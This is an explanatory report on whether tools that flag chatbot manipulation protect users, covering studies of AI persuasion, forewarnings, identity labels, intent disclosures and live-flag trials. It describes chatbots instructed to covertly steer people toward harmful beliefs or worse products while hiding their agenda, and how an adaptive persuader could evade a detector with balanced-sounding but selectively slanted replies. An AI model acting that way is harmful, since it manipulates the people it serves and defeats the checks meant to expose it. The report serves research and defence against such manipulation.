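# Do tools that flag manipulation protect people, or teach persuaders to avoid detection?

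## What is a manipulation-flagging tool, and what would count as success?

A manipulation-flagging tool is software that warns people when a message or its sender may be manipulating them. Recent versions sit beside a chatbot window and check each reply as it arrives. A banner above a social media post or a notice before a sales call also counts. The warning is the *flag*, and the program that decides whether to raise it is the *detector*. Unlike a spam filter, which also has a detector but removes the message, a flagging tool leaves the message in place and lets the person judge.

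Whether such a tool protects anyone depends on how people react to its flags and how persuaders react to the tool. Both reactions can be tested in experiments, but some terms need defining first.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by open argument. *Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness in judgment. A doctor who lays out the survival figures for an operation is persuading the patient, but most people would say that a doctor who makes the patient feel guilty for hesitating is manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats manipulation as the subset of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if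 the evidence survives the person's scrutiny.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, each of which has trouble with some cases. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, usually because the influence is hidden. This fits gaslighting but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone, which people commonly call manipulative. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and even dressing up for a job interview. The second treats manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago's deception of Othello but again misses the nagging teenager. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging and emotional blackmail but not pure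 misdirection.

A definition that joins the accounts with an "or", like the one above (hiding a purpose *or* exploiting a weakness), covers the most cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, deny that any strict definition is possible and think there is no clear boundary between manipulation and ordinary influence.

This matters for software because somebody has to write a definition into the detector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction "contentious" in practice and notes that monitoring AI output for manipulation faces the same difficulty. If Cohen is right, some of any detector's flags will be matters of opinion, however good the software gets.

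### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The *belief shift* is the change between the two ratings.

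Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Returning debaters spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed by 4.1 points. People were also given a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence. The AI systems' effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

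The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. A good deal of its influence therefore looks like open argument delivered very fast, which even a flawless manipulation detector should not flag.

Some of the claims were inaccurate, however, and people were poor at noticing. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). That is a reason to want outside help, but less clearly a reason to want a tool that detects tactics. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information as a route to manipulation, but catching a false statistic in a calm, well-organised paragraph takes fact-checking.

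### One tool in use

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot to help plan a week in Paris. The chatbot describes Hotel A over several warm sentences as a boutique gem and gives Hotel B one flat line. It doesn't mention that Hotel A costs more and has worse public ratings. This scenario comes from *AI Watchdog*, in which Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) test a tool of the same name that they built.

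A program separate from the chatbot now sends the traveller's message and the chatbot's reply to the detector, a language model with written definitions of five manipulative patterns. One of them is brand bias, defined as an obvious imbalance in length or warmth between two options. The reply fits this definition, so the detector returns that label. A cartoon dog beside the chat window barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the traveller a question about the exchange. The chatbot's reply stays on the screen unchanged. The traveller can look up the ratings, ask the chatbot for a fairer comparison, or dismiss the notice and book Hotel A.

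The detector in this example responds to how the reply is written and has no information about which hotel is better. It can therefore miss a slanted recommendation in even-handed prose, or flag honest enthusiasm for a hotel that deserves it. Two rates describe these errors. The *true-positive rate* is the share of manipulative messages that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest messages that it flags.

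### The kinds of notice

A live flag on a particular reply is only one way to warn someone. The traveller could have met any of these:

| Notice | When it appears | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (*forewarning*) | Before the message | A persuasion attempt is coming | "This assistant may try to influence your choice." |
| *Identity label* | Usually alongside the message | The speaker or content is AI | "You are chatting with an AI." |
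| *Intent disclosure* | Before or during the exchange | What the speaker wants them to believe or do | "This assistant is trying to get you to book Hotel A." |
| Live flag | Just after a suspect reply | This reply may be manipulative | "This reply may favour one brand." |

Of the four, only the live flag needs a detector to pick out suspect replies. A forewarning covers the whole conversation, so a persuader can't evade it by rewording replies, but it also doesn't help people tell a fair reply from a slanted one. Identity labels help even less with this, since an honest chatbot and a manipulative one carry the same label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. An intent disclosure is far more specific, but somebody has to know the intent and be willing to reveal it, and a manipulator usually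 is not. Designers can also combine notices. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) flags a chatbot's replies and names the hidden incentive each one may serve.

*Inoculation*, or prebunking, prepares people in advance rather than warning them at the moment of influence. A short game, video or written briefing shows them weakened or explained examples of a tactic so that they resist it when they meet it later. The person becomes the detector, and has to remember the lesson, notice that it applies and act on it. Inoculation therefore needs no access to the conversation, and people can carry the lesson from one chatbot or website to the next, but it depends more on memory and attention than a live flag does.

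### What studies measure

Researchers who test these notices measure different things. Some test whether people recognise the tactic. Others measure changes in belief, or *compliance*, which means doing or choosing what the persuader recommended. Still others measure how far people trust the speaker or the advice. These outcomes often don't change together. In the AI Watchdog trial, one version of the live flag cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, although the people who saw it were no better at pointing out manipulative replies. Smith and colleagues found that their interface lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than it lowered their intention to follow its advice.

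Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done by trying to get around someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, the damage done if the attempt works. They counted manipulative cues in an AI model's messages and measured changes in belief and behaviour among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of those changes. A detector that finds every cue may therefore flag the replies that influence people least, and a chatbot that uses fewer cues may be just as influential.

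Compliance is the outcome closest to harm, so it should get the most weight when measures disagree. But lower compliance isn't always better. It was good in the hotel case because Hotel A was the worse choice. If a chatbot used a guilt trip to get someone to take medicine they needed, a flag that lowered compliance would leave that person worse off, even if the flag was accurate.

### Discernment

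A tool can also make people resist manipulation by making them resist all messages. To guard against this, researchers test honest messages as well as manipulative ones and measure *discernment*, which is how much more people trust the honest messages than the manipulative ones.

An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Without a tool, people trust 80% of honest messages and 60% of manipulative ones. Two companies then offer tools.

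| | Honest messages trusted | Manipulative messages trusted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Tool A | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| Tool B | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

Tool B cuts trust in manipulative messages by 15 points. Researchers who showed people only manipulative messages would report a fairly large success. But Tool B also cuts trust in honest messages by 15 points. The result is *general distrust*, meaning that people trust both kinds of message less and are no better at telling them apart. Tool A slightly lowers trust in honest messages but nearly doubles the gap between trust in honest messages and trust in manipulative ones.

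The difference grows when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, Tool A leads people to reject 20 more manipulative messages than before and 18 more honest ones, which many users might accept. Tool B leads them to reject 15 more manipulative messages and 135 more honest ones. Discernment does not depend on how common manipulation is, so a full judgment of a tool must also take that into account.

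Both patterns appear in real data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants in total. It separated discrimination, the ability to tell reliable news from unreliable, from response bias, a general tendency to believe or doubt. Inoculation improved discrimination without increasing response bias, which is roughly the pattern of Tool A.

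Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a worse case than Tool B in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They gave language models a description of the persuasion strategies common in false claims, then had them rate how believable new claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated true claims as less believable than before (4.82, down from 5.26) and false claims as no less believable, so its discernment halved. Adding a reminder that persuasive wording does not prove a claim false raised discernment well above its starting level. A flag that only names a tactic may carry the same risk for human readers, though a result from a language model cannot establish that.

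### When the persuader can respond

So far, we have considered how a tool affects people while the persuader stays the same, but the persuader may also change. An *adaptive persuader*, human or AI, alters its behaviour in response to a detector or a warning. In the Paris example, the company behind the chatbot might notice that bookings at Hotel A have dropped and that warm praise for it beside a flat one-line description of Hotel B triggers a flag. The company could then have the chatbot describe both hotels fairly. The tool would then protect even travellers who ignore flags, a benefit that a trial with a fixed chatbot could not show. Or the company could give each hotel three balanced-sounding sentences but choose only unflattering facts about Hotel B. That is *evasion*, continuing to manipulate in a form that the detector does not flag. Evasion could leave travellers worse off than having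 no tool if they take the absence of a flag as a sign that the chatbot is being fair.

Trials of flagging tools seldom test whether the tools still protect people once persuaders adapt. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the researchers decided in advance which turns would contain manipulation and what kind, and the chatbot had no incentive to evade the detector. This design allows a clean comparison between groups of participants, but it means the fall in compliance measures protection only against a persuader that never learns.

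Guo and colleagues did part of this. They gave their list of persuasion strategies both to an AI that wrote false claims and to the AI judges rating them. With the list, the writer's claims became more believable to judges who had not been briefed, rising from 2.68 to 2.94 on the same scale. Briefing the judges pushed believability 0.32 points below where it had started. But the judges were all language models playing survey respondents, and the writer got no feedback on which claims got past a briefed judge. A persuader with that feedback could keep rewriting until something worked.

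## Do people resist more when they know a message is meant to persuade them?

People usually resist more when they know a message is meant to persuade them. In chatbot experiments published in 2026, people who were warned that a chatbot might be trying to change their minds shifted their views about half as much as people who weren't warned. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference. Older experiments with speeches and printed messages also found that a warning weakens persuasion, mainly among people who care about the subject and have a chance to think.

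None of these experiments used a detector. People got the notice before the message arrived, so the results show the effect of knowing that a message is meant to persuade, without the errors that software would add. The persuaders also did not adapt, because the older studies used prepared messages and the 2026 chatbots had no way to learn from the people who resisted them.

### Why a warning might work

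A warning gives people time to think of objections before they hear a message, such as a speech calling for higher tuition fees. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied this *counterarguing* in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977). They warned people about a message, had them write down their thoughts, and then delivered the message. Wood and Quinn re-analysed the results in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) and calculated that these people ended up further from the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

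Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) describes a way of resisting that takes less thought. Brehm argued that people value the freedom to hold their own opinions and push back when somebody threatens it. A person who learns that a message is meant to change their attitude may reject it without considering the subject. If reactance is at work, people should show some irritation, and a warning that the speaker intends to persuade them should produce more resistance than one that gives only the topic and the speaker's position.

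In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argue that people learn over a lifetime how salespeople, advertisers and politicians work, and that recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. A shopper may enjoy an assistant's compliment about a coat until learning that the assistant earns commission on it. The shopper may still like the coat, so people who recognise a tactic don't necessarily reject what it promotes. The model suggests that a notice will have most effect when people learn something about the persuader's purpose that they had missed, and little effect when the purpose was already plain.

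### Agreement before the message, resistance after it

Wood and Quinn gathered four decades of forewarning experiments in which the message argued against what people already believed. Some experimenters measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, and others measured them after the message. Wood and Quinn analysed the two sets separately and found opposite effects.

Before hearing a persuasive message, people who had been warned about it moved towards its position by an average of 0.37 standard deviations across 20 studies. After hearing it, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did, by 0.38 standard deviations across 17 studies.

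People seem to agree early to save face. McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965 that a warning makes people worry about seeming gullible, and that moving towards the message in advance lets them feel that nobody talked them into anything. The pooled figures fit this account. People moved by 0.71 when they expected to hear from an expert and hardly at all when they expected a peer. The shift nearly disappeared (0.08) if the experimenter cancelled the message.

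People may also have moved to the middle of the scale to look open-minded, but two findings count against this. Warnings that named only the topic, without saying which side the speaker would take, had little effect, and the shift was not generally larger when people expected to discuss their views in public. Whatever the motive, a researcher who surveyed people immediately after a forewarning could easily conclude that it had backfired, even though the same people would go on to resist the message.

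After the message, warned people were moderately less persuaded than unwarned people, by about 0.38 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of unwarned people. The message still had some effect on warned people. In seven studies with a suitable comparison group, people who got both the warning and the message agreed with its position more than people who got neither, by 0.21 standard deviations. Adding the two differences suggests that the message moved unwarned people by about 0.59 standard deviations and that the warning removed roughly two-thirds of that effect. This estimate is rough because the differences come from different sets of studies.

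The effect of a warning also varies widely between situations, which the averages don't show. In the table below, a positive number means the warning moved people towards the message, and a negative number means it moved them away.

| Situation | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| All studies in the main analysis | +0.37 | −0.38 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for the person | −0.31 | −0.92 |
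| Topic with distant or minor consequences | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Person distracted after the warning | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Person told to write down thoughts after the warning | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Each figure below the top row comes from two to six studies, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern still fits counterarguing best. Warnings worked well when people had a stake in the outcome, as when students thought a new exam would apply to them rather than to students several years later. A distracting task between the warning and the message removed the resistance.

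Reactance explains the results less well. Warnings that stated only the intention to persuade produced about as much resistance (−0.45) as warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.42), although Brehm's theory implies that warnings about intent should have produced more. Wood and Quinn don't rule out reactance, because few of the original experimenters had measured how their warnings made people feel.

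The results on involvement and distraction are discouraging for flagging tools. Somebody choosing a hotel in Paris while answering messages is probably more like the distracted participants than like a student facing an exam. Wood and Quinn suggest that warnings should urge people to think carefully about the subject as well as alert them. The question AI Watchdog's cartoon dog asks the traveller follows similar logic.

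### Learning that you can be fooled

People may also ignore a warning because they think it applies to somebody else. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to tell adverts featuring real experts from those in which an actor or celebrity posed as one. In their first experiment, the lesson made students more discerning, as they found the misleading adverts less persuasive and the honest ones more so.

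In a later experiment, they varied how the lesson dealt with the students' own vulnerability. Some students were told that such adverts could fool them. Others rated an advert, then learned that its expert was a fake and that they had been fooled if they had found it even somewhat convincing. Only the students who had seen their own mistake resisted misleading adverts reliably more than students who had no lesson.

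This seems to conflict with the finding on early agreement. Worry about seeming gullible apparently leads people to move toward a message's position before it arrives, yet showing these students that an advert had fooled them helped them resist. Timing may explain the difference. Before a message arrives, people can protect their pride by agreeing early, but once an advert has fooled them, the best way left to do so is to catch the next one.

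A demonstration of this kind is not always necessary, because the chatbot experiments of 2026 produced resistance without one. It may matter most for people who would otherwise dismiss a warning. A tool could provide a similar demonstration by showing users a recommendation they accepted last week next to the cheaper option that the chatbot left out.

### Labels that only identify an AI

Several governments have turned to identity labels, which are much easier to write than warnings about motives. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested these labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave people a message about a public policy, telling some that an AI had written it, telling others that a human had, and giving the rest no label.

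The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they intended to share it. Disbelief in the labels can't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for conversations. The AI was about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

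Some earlier studies did find that labelling a message as AI-written counted against it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be moved by it. In another study the survey describes, people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet they were just as willing to use or share its advice.

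*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to people's bodily signals, likewise concludes from the wider literature that disclosure changes what people think of AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. That would explain some of the disagreement, since studies will tend to find an effect when they ask for opinions of the source but not when they measure changes in belief.

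### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both an identity label and an intent disclosure. The researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in late July 2026. Each participant rated a policy by answering three questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Participants then had a conversation of two to six rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra and rated the policy again.

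The researchers chose 60 policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in earlier work. They told the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They presented the conversation as outreach by a campaign. Because the chatbot hid its goal, its influence counts as manipulation even where its facts were sound.

One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a note that they would be talking to a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and had been told not to mention this purpose. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and reproduced its instructions. People had to wait at least ten seconds before they could continue past either card.

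People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw the identity label moved 13.1 points, and those who saw the intent disclosure moved 6.3.

The data ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat anything smaller as practically equivalent to no effect. The intent disclosure, by contrast, reduced the shift by about 6.8 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure couldn't correctly recall it afterwards. If it had no effect on them, it reduced the shift among everyone else by about 8.6 points.

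The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies, though this is slightly weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average. The reduction was also clear when the researchers split the policies into a more persuadable and a less persuadable half, and they found no sign that it depended on whether people initially supported the policy.

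People's responses fit counterarguing and persuasion knowledge better than reactance. Those who had seen the disclosure reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than the label group did. In their chat messages, 15.5% of them used an explicit phrase of disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of the label group. They were not significantly angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after the final policy rating, so the answers can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

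The disclosure also combined several pieces of information, and the design cannot show which of them mattered. One rather damning piece was that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose. A campaign that was open from the start would have no such order to disclose, so its notice might have less effect.

People also couldn't leave immediately, because the survey required at least two rounds of conversation. Those who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice (3.4 against 3.0), so the smaller shift didn't come from shorter conversations. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window as soon as they read the disclosure. That would protect them further, but they would also miss any useful information from the chatbot.

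The chatbot could not respond to the notices either, because the researchers deliberately withheld from its server which notice a person had seen. A real campaign would know what its own disclosure said and could instruct the chatbot to address it, perhaps by opening with a frank admission and a few concessions to the other side. It is unknown whether the disclosure would still halve the shift in that case.

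### A general warning

Whoever writes an intent disclosure has to know what that particular chatbot is for. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a notice that does not require this knowledge. It explained that large language models, the software behind chatbots, can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It added that they sometimes make honest mistakes, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

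In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The measure of persuasion averaged four opinion questions and a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. People who had read a warning were 1.8 points less persuaded on a 100-point scale.

In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points. A version that also told a separate group which side the chatbot had instructions to argue reduced it by 3.5 points.

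Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut belief change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The general warning alone cut it by 46%.

The "about half" figure needs careful interpretation. The chatbots in these studies were less persuasive to begin with than the one in the British experiment, so halving their effect removed fewer points. In the second study, the confidence interval for the general warning just included zero, so the evidence for that warning comes largely from the first study and the pooled analysis.

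The study's design may have made the warning look less effective than it was. The chatbot argued against people's starting position unless they were near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if no one has tried to persuade them. Some of the apparent persuasion would therefore have happened without the chatbot, and no warning could have prevented it. The warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

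Naming the chatbot's side had no detectable additional effect. With only about 400 people in each group, the study could have missed a benefit of a few points, so this is weaker evidence than the British result on identity labels. Still, it agrees with the older experiments, in which warnings of intent worked about as well whether or not they gave the speaker's position. The result is also unsurprising because people can tell which side a chatbot is on once it starts defending the death penalty.

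In both sets of experiments, people who had just read that a chatbot was meant to change their minds may have been reluctant to admit that it succeeded. Some of the apparent resistance could therefore be a change in what people report rather than in what they believe. The donation choice in the housing study is a partial check because it sent money to one charity or the other, but it counted for only a fifth of the outcome score.

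### Why a general warning works when an identity label doesn't

The notices tested so far compare as follows.

| Notice | What people learned | Effect on belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label on a written message (Gallegos and colleagues) | An AI or a human wrote this | No significant effect |
| Identity label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The conversation partner is an AI | 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no notice |
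| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may be one-sided | Cut by about 46% |
| General warning plus direction (Orchinik and Rand) | The same, plus the side this chatbot will argue | No detectable gain over the general warning |
| Intent disclosure (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | This chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 6.3 points, against 12.6 with no notice |

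The simplest explanation for the chatbot label's failure is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group of the British experiment, including the group with no notice, said so afterwards. Almost 30% of people who saw no label remembered seeing one. The general warning, by contrast, described motives a chatbot might have, which many people had probably not considered.

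That can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues' readers had only a written message. The label told them something they could not easily have worked out, and they believed it, but their views moved just as far. An identity label seems to fail because it gives people no reason to expect a one-sided account, since both AIs and humans can summarise the evidence fairly or argue a case. Readers who know that somebody may have told an AI to argue a case have a reason to ask what it has left out.

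Timing probably matters as well. In the British experiment, even people who saw no notice tended to agree afterwards that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, scoring about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Disclosing the intent raised this only to about 5.2. But the disclosure group knew before the first message, early enough to treat each claim as an attempt to persuade them.

None of these experiments directly compared a general warning with an identity label, and they differed in country, topic and chatbot. The general warning also mentioned honest mistakes, so part of its effect may come from doubts about the chatbot's accuracy. Those doubts would make people more sceptical even of a chatbot with no motive to persuade them.

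Information about motives doesn't always help. In a study of shopping with a chatbot by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce how often people chose the promoted products. Shoppers see that label constantly, and they may think it means only that a company paid for a place on the list, without suspecting that the chatbot will describe that company's product more warmly. Earlier research on sponsored posts, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, suggests that a disclosure adds little where the persuasive intent is already obvious.

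The studies also measured different things. Choosing a product is compliance, whereas the political experiments mostly recorded stated opinions. A warning that makes people more guarded about a policy might do less for somebody who wants to finish shopping. That would match the weak effect of older warnings on topics people cared little about. The political results are therefore a poor guide to how well a warning would protect the traveller choosing a hotel.

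### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must now make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would already be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The article doesn't prescribe a design for the notice.

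Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their identity label on this rule and ran their experiment in the week before it took effect. Their results suggest that a campaign could comply fully without losing any influence. A bigger or brighter label probably wouldn't change this, since 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it.

The rule may still be worth having. People can have other reasons for wanting to know whether they are talking to a machine, and an automated voice on the telephone may be harder to recognise than a chatbot. The experiment tested only direct conversations, not labels on AI-written posts in a social media feed, but Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that labels are unlikely to make such posts less persuasive.

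Rauchfleisch and Jungherr look to a different EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, for a rule that does reduce influence. That law requires political adverts to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsor, and people must be able to learn how personal data shaped the targeting. It doesn't cover chatbots, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying the same logic to them by adding a statement of the chatbot's purpose and instructions to the notice that Article 50 already requires.

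Disclosing persuasive intent requires no detector, but it depends on the deployer being honest, and deployers have good reasons not to be. In the British experiment, disclosure halved the chatbot's influence and made people more willing to support penalizing the campaign behind it. A dishonest campaign could describe the same chatbot as a neutral guide to the policy, and people who believed this might be less careful than if they had seen no notice.

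Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. Auditors could check their chatbot fairly easily, because its purpose was written in its instructions. It would be much harder to check a model whose developer had trained the preference into it, because there would be no instruction to read.

A general warning avoids this problem because a browser maker or a school could show one without the deployer's help and without knowing what the chatbot is for. But it would also appear beside honest chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's overall trust in generative AI, but they did not test whether the warning also made people resist a chatbot that gave fair advice.

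## Do live flags during an AI conversation reduce its influence?

Live flags reduce a chatbot's influence, at least when the chatbot doesn't adjust to them. In three trials, people who saw flags or alerts during a conversation moved less towards a manipulative chatbot's hidden aim. The reduction ranged from about a quarter to more than three-quarters, but the trials measured different outcomes, and some alerts contained far more information than others.

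Unlike an advance warning, which a distraction can undo before the message arrives, a live flag appears next to the reply it concerns. But by the time the flag appears, the person has usually read the reply and may already agree with it.

### Flags taken from the chatbot's own plan

Smith and colleagues ran the largest trial, with 488 American adults. Participants rated how true eight statements were on a scale from 0 to 100, such as whether overworking leads to better outcomes. They then chose a topic they had rated low and felt unsure about, and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief or decision without revealing that it had an agenda. If somebody asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards high-risk choices. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

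Each participant sent seven to ten messages. The 250 people in the control group used an ordinary chat window, and the other 238 used DISARM, the interface Smith and colleagues built. The DISARM group saw nothing unusual until the chatbot's third reply, when a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and pointed out tactics in the replies they had already read.

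From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them and a description of the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a running summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that showed what share of replies used a tactic.

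People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without flags and 3.3 points with them. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), and there was no sign that it varied between topics. As in Orchinik and Rand's study, some of the shift may only reflect people giving milder answers the second time, so the flags may have removed an even larger share of the real persuasion.

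DISARM built these flags from a private plan, not from a detector's output. The chatbot wrote the plan before each reply, naming the tactic and incentive it would use. Smith and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to measure the effect of flags separately from the effect of detection errors, and because their pilot of a detector that worked from the text alone had failed. The trial therefore estimates the effect of near-perfect flags. A real tool could not read a manipulator's plan and would have to guess the hidden incentive. That incentive may be the most useful thing to know, since naming it resembles the intent disclosure that halved belief shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

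It is also unclear how much the individual flags contributed. Smith and colleagues tested the whole package against a plain chat window, including the notice after the third reply, which was itself a general warning. A single notice in the middle of the conversation might have worked nearly as well.

The flags may have looked more effective than they would be elsewhere because the chatbot was instructed to back off when a person resisted. If a flag prompted someone to object, their belief may have moved less partly because the chatbot then put less pressure on them. A manipulator with money at stake would be more likely to try a different tactic.

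### How people replied to a flagged chatbot

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from people in the flagged group. In 40.5% of them, people carried on the conversation without resistance. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4% and tried to redirect the chatbot in 24.0%, for example by asking for other options. They expressed doubt, discomfort or anger in 7.0% and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%.

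The 40.5% seems high for people whose beliefs barely moved, but more than a third of the messages were written before any flag appeared. People wrote about eight messages each, and the first three came before the notice. Some of the "redirecting" messages also hardly count as resistance. About half of them asked for more specific advice, and one person wanted the names of particular stocks or funds. Smith and colleagues did not sort the control group's messages, so the counts can't show whether flags made people argue more.

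People who resisted in fewer of their messages tended to shift further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). Arguing back may have protected people, but those who were harder to persuade may also have argued more.

### A working detector

The AI Watchdog trial used a detector that worked only from the text of the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Each participant used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained planned manipulation, and after each of these ten the participant made a decision, such as choosing a hotel or accepting a suggestion. Compliance was the share of these decisions in which participants chose the option the chatbot promoted.

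Two groups read a briefing on the five manipulative patterns before the conversation, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing but saw the barking dog during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the dog's alerts, while the other had to type an answer to its question before continuing. People in every group could click an icon to mark any reply they thought was manipulative.

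| Group | Compliance | Manipulative replies that people marked |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts reduced compliance significantly. The difference was clearest in the choice of hotel, where half of the people without a tool chose the more expensive, worse-rated one, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible alerts.

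Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the alerts that required an answer to work best. In earlier research on single decisions, making people stop and think had reduced their overreliance on AI. They suggest that writing an answer may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's reply, but they did not measure attention. The two kinds of alert also did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that requiring an answer weakens an alert.

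With 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Compliance was 9 to 18 points lower in all four groups with a tool than in the group without one. The other three designs may well have helped. The trial provides no good evidence that live alerts work better than a briefing.

People who saw dismissible alerts got them on roughly 13 of the chatbot's 28 replies. The detector missed about one of the ten planned manipulations per person and raised about four alerts on replies where the researchers had planned none. This many alerts may have made some people reluctant to accept anything the chatbot suggested. Results from most of the decisions can't rule this out, because people only chose whether to accept a suggestion, and a suggestion that follows a flattering remark may be good. The hotel choice is better evidence of protection because one option was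 plainly worse.

### Alerts that come with advice

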